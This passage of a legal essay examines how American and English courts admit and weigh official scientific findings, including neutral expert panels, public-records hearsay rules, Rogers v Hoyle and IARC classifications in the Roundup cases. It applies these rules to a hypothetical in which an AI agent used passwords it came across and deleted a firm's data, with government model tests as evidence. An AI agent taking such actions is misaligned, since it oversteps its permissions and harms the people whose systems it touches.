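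Finding a consensus also takes more skill than Cheng allows, because somebody has to decide who belongs to the community. In the haulage case, the community might be the people who build AI agents, the people who test them, or computer security specialists who have dealt with stolen passwords for decades. These groups could easily disagree about whether the behaviour was foreseeable, so a court that picks one of them has done much to decide the case.

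Weighing suits a finding that is strong on some points and weak on others. For example, an expert can take the court through CAISI's DeepSeek test score by score, and the opposing expert can respond. But the court is then back to two hired experts, this time arguing about a government document, and a judge who cannot tell which of them is right. Saks records a long-standing fear that lay people give expert testimony too much weight, and a government's name on the document could make them more likely to do so. The experiments on judges and mock jurors are the best reason to doubt that cross-examination would correct this.

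### Keeping official findings at a distance

Courts require more proof than regulators do. In *McClain v. Metabolife* (2005), four people blamed a herbal weight-loss pill for strokes and a heart attack. The trial judge let their experts testify, although he said he could not "fully and fairly appreciate and evaluate" their methods. The federal appeal court overturned the verdict, partly because agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weigh risks against benefits to protect the public, and may act on much weaker proof than a court requires. Restricting a harmless product is a tolerable mistake for an agency, but a court that makes a company pay for an injury it did not cause has failed at its main task.

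This argument applies even when the agency's science is good, because a jury may mistake "we should restrict this until we know more" for "this probably caused her illness."

A separate argument, distrust of the source, has grown louder in the United States. The Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's research office, produces the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* for federal judges with the National Academies. The latest edition was the first to include a chapter on climate science. In January 2026 a group of Republican state attorneys general demanded the chapter's withdrawal. Schachtman Law's *The FJC Retracts Climate Science Chapter in New Reference Manual* reports that they objected to advocacy in the chapter and by its authors, because the book is meant to give judges disinterested tutorials. The center dropped the chapter about a week later, according to Bloomberg Government's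 *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026). The National Academy of Sciences took the chapter down in August after President Trump called its climate guidance "biased" and "fraudulent", according to Scientific American's *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges’ manual*.

People who favour distance can cite the chapter as advocacy that carried an official name. Their opponents think the scandal was its withdrawal. A letter to the center, published by Senator Wyden's office (2026), said the decision made the judiciary look "susceptible to partisan political pressure". Both complaints count against deferring to an official source without asking who can influence it. If officials can remove a chapter for political reasons, a judge has to consider whether they could also keep one for the same reasons.

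The third argument is procedural. A witness has to answer questions under oath about what she left out, who paid her and how sure she is. People who write a published report normally do not, and an expert who relies on it can truthfully say that he was not there when it was written.

### Experts appointed by the court

A judge who wants neutral advice can also appoint an expert. Hand proposed in 1901 that experts called by neither side should advise the jury on the general scientific propositions in a case. Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now lets a federal judge appoint an expert of her own choosing, whom either party may question before trial and cross-examine at trial. English judges can order the parties to share a single joint expert. The practice never became common in America. Cheng argues that judges think it improper to take so active a part and that lawyers fear losing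 control of the case.

The main exception was the litigation over silicone breast implants. Thousands of women said that leaking silicone had given them diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. In 1992 the FDA took most silicone implants off the general market because manufacturers had not proved them safe, which is different from finding that they caused disease. That June, federal cases from across the country went to Judge Sam Pointer in Alabama for joint pretrial proceedings. By October 1999 he had received more than 27,000 of them.

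*Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001), written for the Federal Judicial Center, examines Judge Pointer's experiment with a national panel of experts. One of the manufacturers suggested such a panel in 1994, but Pointer refused because it would be expensive and the science was moving fast. Two years later, judges in New York and Oregon began to set up their own panels. The claimants' lawyers feared that a series of local hearings would exclude their experts, so they asked Pointer for a single national panel. This time the manufacturers objected. In his order, Pointer wondered whether they actually wanted the panel, like Br'er Rabbit begging not to be thrown into the briar patch.

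In August and September 1996 Pointer appointed an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a rheumatologist and a toxicologist. The people who selected them spent about half their time checking candidates for conflicts of interest. Pointer asked the four whether the scientific literature gave a basis for concluding that implants cause disease, and whether reasonable scientists might disagree with the panel's answer. The second question is close to Cheng's. The parties sent the panel more than 35 feet of documents, and in July 1997 it heard both sides' experts for three days, according to Business Insurance's *Judge convenes medical panel to assess breast implant claims* (1997).

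The panel reported in November 1998. The toxicologist concluded from the animal studies that silicone did not make autoimmune disease more common or more severe. The immunologist found many of the studies badly designed and saw no sign of a general immune abnormality in women with implants. The epidemiologist found no association between implants and connective tissue disease. The rheumatologist noted that many of the women's complaints are common in the general population and found no pattern distinctive of silicone.

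The lawyers then questioned the panel and learned things they could not have learned from the report. One member had disclosed a $5,000 contribution from a manufacturer to a conference he was organising, but not a $500 contribution from a second manufacturer. He had also taken $750 from the second company for attending a half-day meeting. The Los Angeles Times' *Breast Implant Panel Accused of Conflict* named him as the rheumatologist Peter Tugwell and the second company as Bristol-Myers Squibb, which replied that its dealings with him concerned arthritis treatments. The claimants asked Pointer to dismiss the whole panel. He found Tugwell's work unbiased and refused, but let the claimants cross-examine him on videotape about the payments. Pointer also rejected their broader argument that industry money had made neutral scientists impossible to find, because accepting it would have ruled out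 many of the best-qualified academics.

In the summer of 1999 the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, published a review that Congress had ordered. *The Future of Breast Implant Litigation May Be a Bust* (1999), a National Center for Public Policy Research piece openly hostile to claimants' lawyers, summarised it as finding that implants cannot be shown to cause connective tissue disease. Hooper and colleagues count the review among the later independent ones that agreed with Pointer's panel. The Institute's committee had examined the panel's report in an appendix, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than if the committee had not seen it.

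The panel changed the litigation mostly through settlements and judges' rulings. Claims for general illness dropped out of settlement talks and the sums fell, although cases kept settling at about the same rate. Judges cited the panel's report, usually with other reviews, when they excluded experts who blamed silicone for such illnesses. One defence lawyer said that the panel's work would "give nonscientist judges the courage and confidence to rule". A judge in Washington kept the panel's findings from a jury, which awarded $10 million, but then set the award aside for lack of reliable scientific evidence. The videotaped testimony, which Pointer had regarded as the panel's main product, was still being edited in March 2001.

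The exercise took three years and cost over $2.2 million, more than half of it for lawyers to represent the panel. Hooper and colleagues advise judges to appoint such panels only in extraordinary cases. Judge Robert Jones of the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon had used four technical advisers, who took about four months and cost $76,000. The court called this process unique in federal practice in *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (1996). But the advisers faced only limited questioning, and Jones excluded the testimony of the claimants' epidemiologists even though one adviser thought the epidemiologists had generally reasoned soundly. A single haulage firm could perhaps afford the Oregon version. Using a published official finding would cost the firm almost nothing, but the firm would be limited to the question the officials had chosen to answer.

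### Where the positions part

Hardly anyone applies the same position to every document. The lawyers in the implant cases mostly judged the panel by whether it had helped their clients. A more useful question is what a judge would need to know about a particular finding before deciding how to treat it.

One question is whether the finding can be admitted at all. Cheng's rule works only if the jury can learn what the report says about the field. Under the weighing approach, an expert can often present the report's substance. Someone who wants courts to keep their distance from official science might let a jury hear of the report only to show that a party had notice.

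A judge must also ask whether the finding answers the court's question. Even Cheng would not let scientists decide how much care a developer owed. The disagreement is over factual findings that officials made for another purpose, such as setting a precautionary restriction or testing a model under conditions unlike those of the case.

Whether the finding reports agreement among experts matters most to those who would defer, and it leads them to rank the AI sources oddly. Under Cheng's rule, a statement in the International AI Safety Report about what researchers generally accept could count for more than a UK AISI experiment, because one institute's result is not yet the view of a field. A judge who weighs the evidence might rank them the other way round, since an expert can scrutinize an experiment in detail but has much less to examine in a summary sentence.

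The last difference is whether the source is independent and open to checking. The $500 and the $750 came out only under sworn questioning, even though the selection panel had screened every member for conflicts. Supporters of deference can reply that scientists check each other's work better than lawyers do, which is often true of published medical studies. That reply is harder to rely on when a government institute has tested an AI model before release and outside researchers cannot get the same access to repeat the test.

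## Whether an official report can be put before a court

The haulage firm can use a published finding only if the judge admits it, and American and English judges apply very different rules. In this example, the firm has three documents. The first is a CAISI test in which the model inside the agent broke into a small simulated network. The second is a UK AISI report that agents built on similar models sometimes use passwords they come across. The third is the International AI Safety Report, which includes a passage on why testing before release has become less reliable.

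### Hearsay and public records in American courts

The Federal Rules of Evidence govern trials in the US federal courts. Congress enacted them in 1975, and both Congress and the Supreme Court have since amended them (foreword to US Courts, *Federal Rules of Evidence*, 2024). All three documents are statements made outside court, and the hearsay rule generally excludes such statements when a party offers them to prove that what they say is true. The rule does not apply if the firm only wants to show that the developer had a warning. If the developer has repeated the finding as true in its own safety documents, the firm can also use those statements against it. But if the firm wants the jury to accept that agents behave as UK AISI reported, it needs an exception to the rule.

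The obvious exception is for public records. *Rule 803*, paragraph (8), lets a party in a civil case use a record of a "public office" that sets out "factual findings from a legally authorized investigation", unless the opponent shows that the source or the circumstances make it untrustworthy. The text in the U.S. Code (2011) left open which side had to prove this, and a 2014 amendment put the burden on the opponent. A developer that objects to a CAISI test therefore has to give the judge a reason to distrust it.

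The leading decision is the US Supreme Court's *Beech Aircraft Corp. v. Rainey* (1988). In July 1982 a Navy training plane practising landings turned too early, banked hard to avoid another aircraft and crashed, killing the instructor, Barbara Ann Rainey, and her student. Their spouses sued the manufacturer, claiming that the engine had lost power. The manufacturer blamed the pilots and offered as evidence a report that a Navy officer had completed within six weeks of the crash. The officer wrote that it was almost impossible to determine exactly what had happened, but that the most probable cause was the pilots' failure to keep the proper interval from other aircraft. The trial judge let the jury see that opinion but not the officer's remark that a loss of power was still possible. The jury found for the manufacturer.

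The spouses argued that "factual findings" meant facts and not an investigator's opinions. Congress had given no clear guidance, since the House committee that considered the rule wanted opinions excluded and the Senate committee wanted them admitted. The Supreme Court held that conclusions are admissible along with the rest of a report if they rest on a factual investigation and are trustworthy. It thought any line between fact and opinion would be arbitrary. For example, everyone had accepted as fact Morgan's statement that the engine was running at reduced power on impact, but Morgan had presumably inferred this from the wreckage.

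The rule in *Rainey* matters for model evaluations because almost all of their important findings are inferences. If CAISI observes that a model completed a certain number of steps of a simulated attack and concludes that it can attack weakly defended networks, both statements can go to the jury. The Court expressly left open whether an official's legal conclusions are also admissible, and lower courts have mostly excluded them since. So if a CAISI official wrote that a developer's testing had been negligent, a court would probably exclude that sentence.

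### Trustworthiness

The committee that drafted the rules suggested four factors for judges to consider when deciding whether a report is trustworthy: how promptly the investigation took place, how skilled or experienced the investigator was, whether there was a hearing, and whether the prospect of litigation might have biased the investigator. Judges may also consider other factors. In a footnote, the US Supreme Court mentioned *Fraley v. Rockwell* (1979), an earlier case about another Navy crash, in which the judge excluded the report because "an inexperienced investigator in a highly complex field" had prepared it.

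CAISI and UK AISI have the skill to test models, and neither does so in order to win lawsuits. Whether a test is prompt enough depends on the case, since a test from April may describe a model that the developer had changed by June. Neither institute holds a hearing at which a developer can contest the evidence, but that is only one of several considerations. A developer could also challenge an institute's independence from ministers or from the companies it tests.

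The word "preliminary" may be a greater obstacle to admission. In *City of New York v. Pullman* (1981), a dispute about defective subway cars, a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of an interim report by agency staff because it was a tentative recommendation to the head of the agency, not the agency's own finding. UK AISI and CAISI called their Kimi K3 results preliminary but published them as their own findings, so *Pullman* is an imperfect comparison. A cautious judge could still rely on the case to exclude the document.

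Trial judges have a lot of freedom in deciding whether to admit an official report. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, an advocacy group that asked for an update to the official note on the rule, pointed out that appeals courts overturn these rulings only for abuse of discretion and that many are never published. Two judges could treat the same CAISI test differently without either being reversed.

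*Rainey* also limits selective quotation. Rainey's husband, a Navy flight instructor, had written to Morgan disputing his findings. At trial, the manufacturer's lawyers asked him about two passages that seemed to support pilot error, and the judge stopped his own lawyer from showing that the letter blamed the engine. The Supreme Court held that this gave the jury a distorted picture, and the spouses won a new trial on that ground. If the haulage firm reads out the step that Kimi K3 reached in the simulated network, the developer can insist that the jury also hear that the network had no defenders.

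### Public offices and authorised investigations

CAISI is part of a federal department, so it is plainly a public office. It is less clear whether its tests are "legally authorized" investigations, because developers take part voluntarily and CAISI cannot compel anyone. A developer might argue that an investigation means an official inquiry into an event, with the power to demand answers.

That argument is probably wrong. The rule requires legal authority and does not mention compulsion. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 allows NIST to carry out measurement research on trustworthy AI. Morgan had weaker authority, since he acted on his squadron commander's order under a Navy legal manual. Nobody challenged his authority, so *Rainey* did not decide the point, but the Court sided with two appeal decisions that bear closely on it. *Kehm v. Procter & Gamble* (1983) and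 *Ellis v. International Playtex* (1984) concerned women who had developed toxic shock syndrome after using tampons. In both, the claimants relied on studies by the federal Centers for Disease Control that compared women who fell ill with women who did not. These were scientific studies of a product's dangers, based on voluntary interviews, and the appeal courts treated them as findings from an authorised investigation. A CAISI test resembles them more than it resembles a crash inquiry.

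UK AISI is a foreign institute, but nothing in the wording limits "public office" to American ones. In *United States v. Grady* (1976), a federal appeal court in New York accepted police records from Northern Ireland listing the serial numbers of weapons found there. Those were routine entries, though, and an institute's opinion about why an agent misbehaved is much more contestable. UK AISI also has no statute of its own, so the firm would have to explain to an American judge that a British department may do research without one. The judge might reasonably want evidence of English law on that.

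The International AI Safety Report fits the exception badly. The firm could argue that it is a British public record because the British government commissioned it, but no government controlled its content. A review of other people's studies is also hard to describe as an investigation. The American rules require a separate exception for each layer of hearsay, so a university experiment does not become admissible because a panel summarised it. The UN's scientific panel has a better claim to be a public body, since the General Assembly created it, but each layer of hearsay in its reports will also need its own exception.

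### Reports that reach the jury through an expert

An expert witness can use a report that the judge would not admit by itself. Rule 702 determines whether the expert may testify. The Supreme Court gave the rule its modern meaning in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a suit claiming that the morning sickness drug Bendectin had caused two children's serious birth defects. Until then, many courts had asked only whether the expert's method was generally accepted in the field. The Court held that the judge must decide whether the reasoning is scientifically valid and fits the facts of the case. It suggested asking whether the theory can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its known error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether it is generally accepted.

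A December 2023 amendment made the rule stricter in practice. The party calling the expert must now show that it is more likely than not that the testimony rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. The rulemakers thought too many judges had been leaving these matters to the jury as questions of weight.

The last requirement is the hardest for the haulage firm to meet. Its expert may want to say that because UK AISI saw agents built on one company's model use passwords they had found, the developer's agent probably did the same, even though it had a different model and different permissions. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an opinion if there is too great a gap between the data and the conclusion. The expert would need evidence to close that gap, such as a rerun of the task with the developer's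 agent. The developer's expert has a similar difficulty, because the International AI Safety Report's general remarks about the limits of testing do not establish that a particular live-internet test would have missed this behaviour.

Rule 702 applies to witnesses. When a report is offered as a public record, the court ordinarily considers only whether it is trustworthy, and the opponent must show that it is not. So a court may examine a government institute's methods less closely than those of a hired expert who used the same benchmark.

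Under Rule 703, experts may rely on inadmissible material if others in their field would reasonably do so. An AI security specialist could rely on all three documents this way. But the jury may learn the contents of such material only if its value in helping them assess the opinion substantially outweighs the risk of prejudice. Even then, the material only explains the opinion and does not count as proof. An expert who did little more than read out UK AISI's conclusions would invite an objection that the firm was using the testimony to get hearsay before the jury.

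The learned-treatise exception, Rule 803(18), suits the International AI Safety Report best. It covers a statement in a treatise, periodical or pamphlet if an expert relies on it in testimony or the other side puts it to an expert in cross-examination. The witness, another expert or the judge must first establish the publication as a reliable authority. The lawyer may then read the passage aloud, and the jury may accept it as true, but the document may not go into the jury room as an exhibit. The developer's expert cannot avoid questions about the report by refusing to recognise it, because the firm's own expert can vouch for it. The network of institutes' best-practice document could be used in the same way. A one-off test report is less like a treatise, and an expert would find it harder to call a single set of results an authority in the field.

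These are the federal rules, and state courts have their own. California's exception for public records covers a record of an "act, condition, or event", and the state's courts have generally not applied it to an official's opinions. An expert in California also may not present hearsay about the case at hand as true, but may relate general background knowledge. A UK AISI finding about AI agents in general would probably count as background, but an official report on the incident in dispute would not.

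### Facts that a judge may accept without proof

A judge can also take judicial notice of a fact, which means accepting it without evidence. Rule 201 allows this only for facts that are not open to reasonable dispute, either because they are generally known locally or because sources "whose accuracy cannot reasonably be questioned" confirm them. In a civil case the jury must then treat the fact as conclusive.

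An American judge could safely take judicial notice that the second full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026 and contained a certain passage. That would help a firm trying to prove that a warning was available before the deletion. Taking judicial notice that the passage is correct would be less safe, because the developer would have no chance to rebut it and what agents can do has been changing every few months. A judge should not take judicial notice of a capability score just because a government published it.

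### Accident reports that Congress keeps out

Congress has barred some official reports from damages suits, however reliable they are. The best known bar covers accident reports by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and other transport accidents. Section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code prohibits admitting or using any part of such a report in a civil action for damages resulting from a matter mentioned in it. The Board distinguishes its own reports, which give a probable cause, from its investigators' factual reports, which courts admit. Lawyers in a crash case can therefore use the measurements and the wreckage analysis but have to prove the cause themselves. Morgan's report could go to the jury because it came from the Navy, not the Board.

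NIST has its own statute limiting the use of its reports in court, and a developer's lawyer may well invoke it against a CAISI report because CAISI is part of NIST. The first sentence of section 281a of title 15, headed *Structural failures* in the U.S. Code (2024), lets NIST investigate why a building or other structure used or occupied by the general public has failed, after consulting local authorities. Under the second sentence, if a report comes from "such investigation", no court may admit any part of it, and no party may use it, in a suit for damages over something the report mentions. The same ban covers reports that NIST produces under the National Construction Safety Team Act.

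Section 281a does not cover CAISI's model tests, because the word "such" limits the ban to the kind of investigation described in the section's first sentence. A test of an AI model is not an inquiry into a structural failure, and a haulage firm's server is not a structure that the public occupies. The section's history supports this reading. The U.S. Code's *Structural failures* (2001) applied the ban only to reports from structural-failure investigations. According to the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Structural failures*, in October 2002 Congress added investigations under the Construction Safety Team Act, a law it passed after the collapse of the World Trade Center. Congress would hardly have needed to add a second kind of building investigation if the section had already covered everything NIST investigates.

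The ban could matter to an AI case if a building collapsed and NIST found that an AI system had miscalculated the loads. It would then cover the report, including any part that CAISI's staff had contributed. Because the report could be neither admitted nor "used", an expert probably could not rely on it under Rule 703 either. Both this section and the transport section apply only to damages claims, so neither would stop a state from using such a report in a suit for civil penalties, which California is seeking over the Hugging Face attack.

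### Getting officials to testify

When a court admits an official report, lawyers on either side will often want to question the people who wrote it, but the public-records exception does not require those people to attend. The US Supreme Court noted in *Rainey* that the exception already rests on the assumption that cross-examination is not essential for official investigative reports. It treated the opponent's right to present contrary evidence as the ultimate safeguard.

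CAISI's staff would be hard to call as witnesses. Since *Touhy v. Ragen* (1951), federal departments have been able to forbid their employees to answer a subpoena without permission. The Commerce Department's regulations (15 CFR Part 15) require its employees to get approval from the department's lawyers before they testify about official work. In a dispute between private parties, the department generally lets them testify only to facts, not as expert witnesses, to save staff time and public money and to avoid seeming to take sides. A CAISI engineer might be allowed to confirm how many attempts the model had at each task, but probably not to say whether a careful developer would have run the same test, which is what the haulage firm most wants to ask. A party can challenge a refusal in federal court, but a state court generally cannot force a federal employee to appear. An American subpoena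 ordinarily does not bind UK AISI's staff in London, so the firm would have to ask the English courts to take their evidence.

### Expert opinion in English courts

England dropped most of these rules for civil cases in the Civil Evidence Act 1995. Under section 1, a civil court may not exclude evidence because it is hearsay, however many layers there are. Section 4 leaves the judge to decide how much weight to give a hearsay statement. The judge may consider whether the party could reasonably have called the person who made it as a witness, whether that person made it at the time of the events, whether it is second-hand, and whether that person edited it or wrote it for a particular purpose. The other side can ask the court for permission to call and cross-examine that person.

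The rule about opinions, in particular the rule in *Hollington v Hewthorn* (1943), can still keep an official report out. After a road collision, magistrates convicted one driver of careless driving. The owner of the other car sued, but his son, who had been driving it, died before the trial. With no witness, the owner tried to rely on the conviction. The Court of Appeal held that the magistrates' opinion was irrelevant, and he lost. Parliament reversed the result for criminal convictions in 1968, but the rule still applies to other findings. Courts have used it to exclude the findings of a coroner's jury, a solicitors' disciplinary tribunal and an inquiry by Lord Justice Bingham into the Bank of England's supervision of BCCI, a collapsed bank. According to a Lexis+ digest, the judge in *Cotham School v Bristol City Council*, a dispute about a village green, excluded an inspector's findings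 of fact for the same reason.

The most important case for AI reports is about a Tiger Moth, a vintage biplane that crashed in Dorset in May 2011, killing the passenger, Orlando Rogers. His mother and sister sued the pilot, Scott Hoyle, alleging that he had tried to fly a loop too low and without proper training. Hoyle said he had not attempted a loop and that the rudder pedals had jammed. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), part of the Department for Transport, had examined the wreckage, analysed the satellite tracking data and interviewed witnesses who described a loop. Its report helped the family's case, and Hoyle asked the court to exclude it.

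In *Rogers & Anor v Hoyle*, Mr Justice Leggatt (2013) admitted the whole report. He thought it absurd to take *Hollington* literally, because a conviction obviously makes it more likely that the driver was careless. In his view, the rule really rests on a judge's duty to reach her own decision on the evidence and not defer to someone who was no better placed to decide. That reasoning does not apply to experts. A tribunal has to decide on what the parties put before it, whereas the AAIB's inspectors could draw on their own observations, technical knowledge and experience of earlier crashes. Leggatt wrote that, unless the law forbade it, it would be "foolish and blinkered to ignore such a valuable resource".

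Hoyle appealed and lost. The judgment of Lord Justice Clarke (2014), in *Scott Hoyle v Julia Mary Rogers and Another*, dealt with three arguments.

Hoyle's lawyers relied first on *Hollington*. The Court of Appeal agreed with Leggatt that the *Hollington* rule now rests on the fairness of the trial and does not cover expert opinion. The barrister Sheehan (2014) explains in *Court of Appeal clarifies law on expert evidence* that the court distinguished the Bingham report because Bingham had acted in a judicial or quasi-judicial role, not as an expert. Sheehan appeared for the Secretary of State for Transport in the appeal.

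They also said that the report broke Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules, which controls expert evidence. Under Part 35, a party needs the court's permission to call an expert, and the expert's duty to help the court overrides any duty to whoever is paying, as quoted in the Upper Tribunal's *Fenech and Dunne v The FCA*. The AAIB's authors had given no undertaking to comply with that duty, and the report did not name them. The court held that Part 35 covers only experts instructed for the purpose of the proceedings. The AAIB had written its report for a different purpose, so the family needed no permission.

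Finally, Hoyle asked the court to use its general power under Part 32 to exclude admissible evidence. The law firm HFW (2014) reports that the Department for Transport and the International Air Transport Association, an airline trade body, both supported him. They feared that people would stop helping investigators if the reports were used in litigation. The court was not persuaded that this danger was great enough to justify excluding AAIB reports generally. It noted that Parliament had restricted the use of other reports but not these. For example, parts of marine accident reports are inadmissible in proceedings about blame unless a court decides otherwise. Kingsley Napley's *Case update* (2014) quotes Clarke's description of the AAIB report as "authoritative, independent, prompt and detailed". Clarke also found it hard to justify withholding from a judge a document that anyone else could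 read.

The court left the objections to the report to the trial judge as questions of weight. She could take into account that the report did not name its authors, that it summarised witnesses without identifying them or quoting them in full, and that nobody could see what evidence the inspectors had discarded. She would give no weight to opinions that needed no expertise, such as which eyewitness to believe, because she could judge that equally well herself. But the parties did not have to delete such passages from the report. She could read all of it and disregard what was inadmissible.

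A UK AISI report on agent behaviour should be admissible in England on this reasoning. Specialists wrote it for a purpose other than the lawsuit, and Kingsley Napley quotes the court as saying that the bar for counting as an expert "is not particularly high". It might carry less weight than the AAIB's report, however. The AAIB had inspected the aircraft that crashed, with legal powers to enter the site, demand documents and question witnesses, while UK AISI would be reporting on other agents, using whatever access their developers had agreed to give. A report by the institute on the deletion itself would be much closer to the Tiger Moth case, but if the firm had asked for it with the lawsuit in mind, Part 35 might apply. Sheehan expected disputes on that point, and expected parties to summon the people who write such reports to court.

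The English test is expertise, not official status, so CAISI's results and the International AI Safety Report are admitted on the same terms as a report from a university or a private testing company. The court doesn't need to decide whether either comes from a public office. The 1995 Act, in the section headed *Evidence formerly admissible at common law*, also preserves an old rule that published works, including scientific ones, are evidence of "facts of a public nature". The firm could cite this rule for the International AI Safety Report but hardly needs to. Where that report passes on other researchers' results, a judge will want to see the original studies before relying on those results for anything important.

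## Whether a hazard finding answers a question of liability: cancer classifications in court

A judge who admits an official finding still has to decide whether it answers the question in the case. American courts have often faced this problem with the cancer classifications of the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency. IARC assesses whether a substance can cause cancer, but a claimant has to prove that a product can cause her kind of cancer at the doses people actually encounter, and that it caused hers. The haulage firm would face a similar mismatch if it relied on a test in which a model broke into a simulated network.

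### How IARC classifies a substance

As Callahan (2023) explains in *NAWG v. Bonta*, a case about warning labels, IARC selects a substance for review if people come into contact with it and there is some evidence or suspicion that it causes cancer. A working group of scientists then meets to assess the published research and write a monograph, without running experiments of its own. The group reviews studies of cancer in people and laboratory animals, and "mechanistic" studies of what the substance does inside cells, such as damaging DNA.

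The scientists grade the human and animal evidence in standard terms. "Sufficient" means that the studies have established a causal relationship. "Limited" evidence in humans means that researchers have seen an association and a causal explanation is credible, but they cannot confidently rule out chance, bias or confounding (the influence of some other factor). The overall classification follows from these grades almost by formula. Under the rules in force in 2015, which IARC revised in 2019, the usual combinations were:

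| Group | Label | Evidence in humans | Evidence in animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic | Sufficient | Any |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | Limited | Sufficient |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Limited | Less than sufficient |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Inadequate | Sufficient |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Inadequate | Inadequate or limited |

Mechanistic evidence can raise a substance's classification. For example, a substance can reach Group 2A despite inadequate evidence in humans if it causes cancer in animals by a mechanism that also operates in people.

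IARC's groups rank the strength of the evidence that an agent can cause cancer, not how much cancer it causes. Tobacco smoke and processed meat are both in Group 1 because the evidence for each is convincing, although smoking causes far more cancer. IARC calls an agent a hazard if it can cause cancer under some circumstances, and uses "risk" for the amount of cancer expected from a given exposure. It identifies hazards even when the risk at present exposures is very low, because a new use might expose people to much more. "Probably carcinogenic" means the evidence is stronger than for "possibly carcinogenic", but neither term has a numerical meaning, so "probably" does not mean a probability above one half.

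Glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, is the most widely used herbicide in the world. Seventeen scientists met from 3 to 10 March 2015 to assess it and several other pesticides. They found sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in animals and limited evidence that it does so in humans, mainly concerning non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the white blood cells. They combined the human studies and found that people who had used glyphosate had about 1.3 times the lymphoma risk of people who had not, with a margin of error from 1.03 to 1.65. The scientists placed glyphosate in Group 2A, and many lawsuits followed.

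### Regulators' lower threshold of proof

Courts were wary of this kind of evidence long before the glyphosate cases. In *Allen v. Pennsylvania Engineering* (1996), the family of a hospital worker blamed his fatal brain cancer on ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilise equipment. IARC had put the gas in Group 1 two years earlier, and federal agencies also treated it as a carcinogen. The family's experts used the agencies' "weight of the evidence" method, which combines human, animal and cell studies into one judgement. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi upheld the exclusion of their testimony. The judges reasoned that regulators may act on weaker proof than a court requires, as the *McClain* court did nine years later in the weight-loss pill case. Large studies of workers had also found no link between the gas and brain cancer specifically.

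Even IARC's highest classification was not enough to get this family's case to trial. But *Allen* does not stop experts from combining different kinds of evidence. In *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products* (2011), the appeals court in Boston allowed an expert to do this in concluding that benzene can cause a rare leukaemia. An expert who weighs the evidence for a court is in a better position than one who relies on a conclusion an agency reached for prevention.

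### Why "probably carcinogenic" was not enough

By July 2018, more than 400 federal Roundup cases were before Judge Vince Chhabria in San Francisco for joint pretrial proceedings. *In re Roundup Prods. Liab. Litig* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2018) required him to decide whether the claimants had enough evidence of general causation, meaning enough for a reasonable jury to find it more likely than not that glyphosate can cause non-Hodgkin's lymphoma at doses people might realistically receive. He gave the example of a professional gardener who had sprayed Roundup several times a week for decades without protective equipment. Every case would end unless the claimants had at least one reliable expert opinion on this point.

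The *Monsanto MDL Daubert Oral Argument Transcript* (2018) records that, at a hearing that March, Chhabria listed IARC's role among the "easy questions". He said IARC's conclusion was not enough to establish what the claimants needed to show.

Chhabria's July order explains why IARC's classification did not settle the question before the court. IARC assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose, while the court needed evidence about realistic doses. The classification covers cancer in general, while every claimant alleged one particular cancer. A civil jury must also decide whether a claim is more likely true than not, and IARC's "probably" does not mean that. Even Alfred Neugut, an epidemiologist testifying for the claimants, got this last point wrong. He said the classification meant the working group was 70 to 90% certain, although IARC's rules disclaim any such figure. Chhabria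 excluded his testimony for this and several other errors.

The judge also thought the human evidence rather weak. Much of it came from case-control studies, which compare the past exposures of people with and without a disease. One study of Midwestern farming states found that the odds of having used glyphosate were 2.1 times as high among lymphoma patients. A more cautious statistical model of the same data gave 1.6, with a margin of error that included no effect. The Agricultural Health Study, a government project that followed more than 50,000 people over many years, found no association. Chhabria thought the evidence as a whole too equivocal to conclude firmly that glyphosate causes the disease.

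Charles Jameson, a toxicologist, had sat on IARC's glyphosate working group and led its review of the animal studies. For the litigation he did another hazard assessment by IARC's method. Chhabria accepted it as sound science but held that it did not establish general causation. At the hearing, the claimants' lawyers asked Jameson to say that glyphosate was causing lymphoma at current exposures, and he did, but his analysis did not support that claim. Chhabria blamed the lawyers, reasoning that a scientist could not be expected to know how a hazard assessment differs from the standard of proof in a civil case. He warned that experts who "simply parrot" IARC might not be allowed to testify at trial, because they could draw the jury into an abstract debate about public health bodies.

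The court admitted testimony from three of the claimants' experts, Christopher Portier, Beate Ritz and Dennis Weisenburger. They had reviewed the underlying studies and reached their own conclusions about whether glyphosate causes lymphoma in people who use it. They used the Bradford Hill criteria, nine considerations epidemiologists use to judge whether an association is causal, such as its strength, its consistency across studies and whether more exposure brings more disease. Portier gave most weight to consistency. The individual results were modest, but he thought it unlikely that so many studies would show an effect in the same direction by chance. Weisenburger had focused his opinion on exposure at work and in the environment from the start, so it matched the court's question well.

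Chhabria was not convinced by these experts. He barred Portier from using a new method of pooling rodent studies and excluded a misleading chart by Ritz that ignored the effect of other pesticides. He called the question very close. But appeal decisions in his circuit required him to leave shaky opinions to cross-examination and the jury if the methods were scientifically acceptable.

He also found part of IARC's work more useful than its overall classification. The conclusion that glyphosate causes cancer in laboratory animals was "quite relevant" because it made a causal link in humans more plausible, and Jameson could testify about it. A lawyer using an official report should therefore check its narrower conclusions, because one may fit the case better than the summary does.

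The same court applied its approach to a published study six years later, in *Pretrial Order No. 293* (2024). A claimant's only expert on general causation, the toxicologist Luoping Zhang, submitted two of her journal articles instead of writing a report. The main one combined six earlier studies and reported a 41% higher risk of lymphoma after high exposure to glyphosate products. Chhabria called it junk science because Zhang had used only the most exposed people from three of the studies but everyone from the other three, so the result did not measure the risk to highly exposed people.

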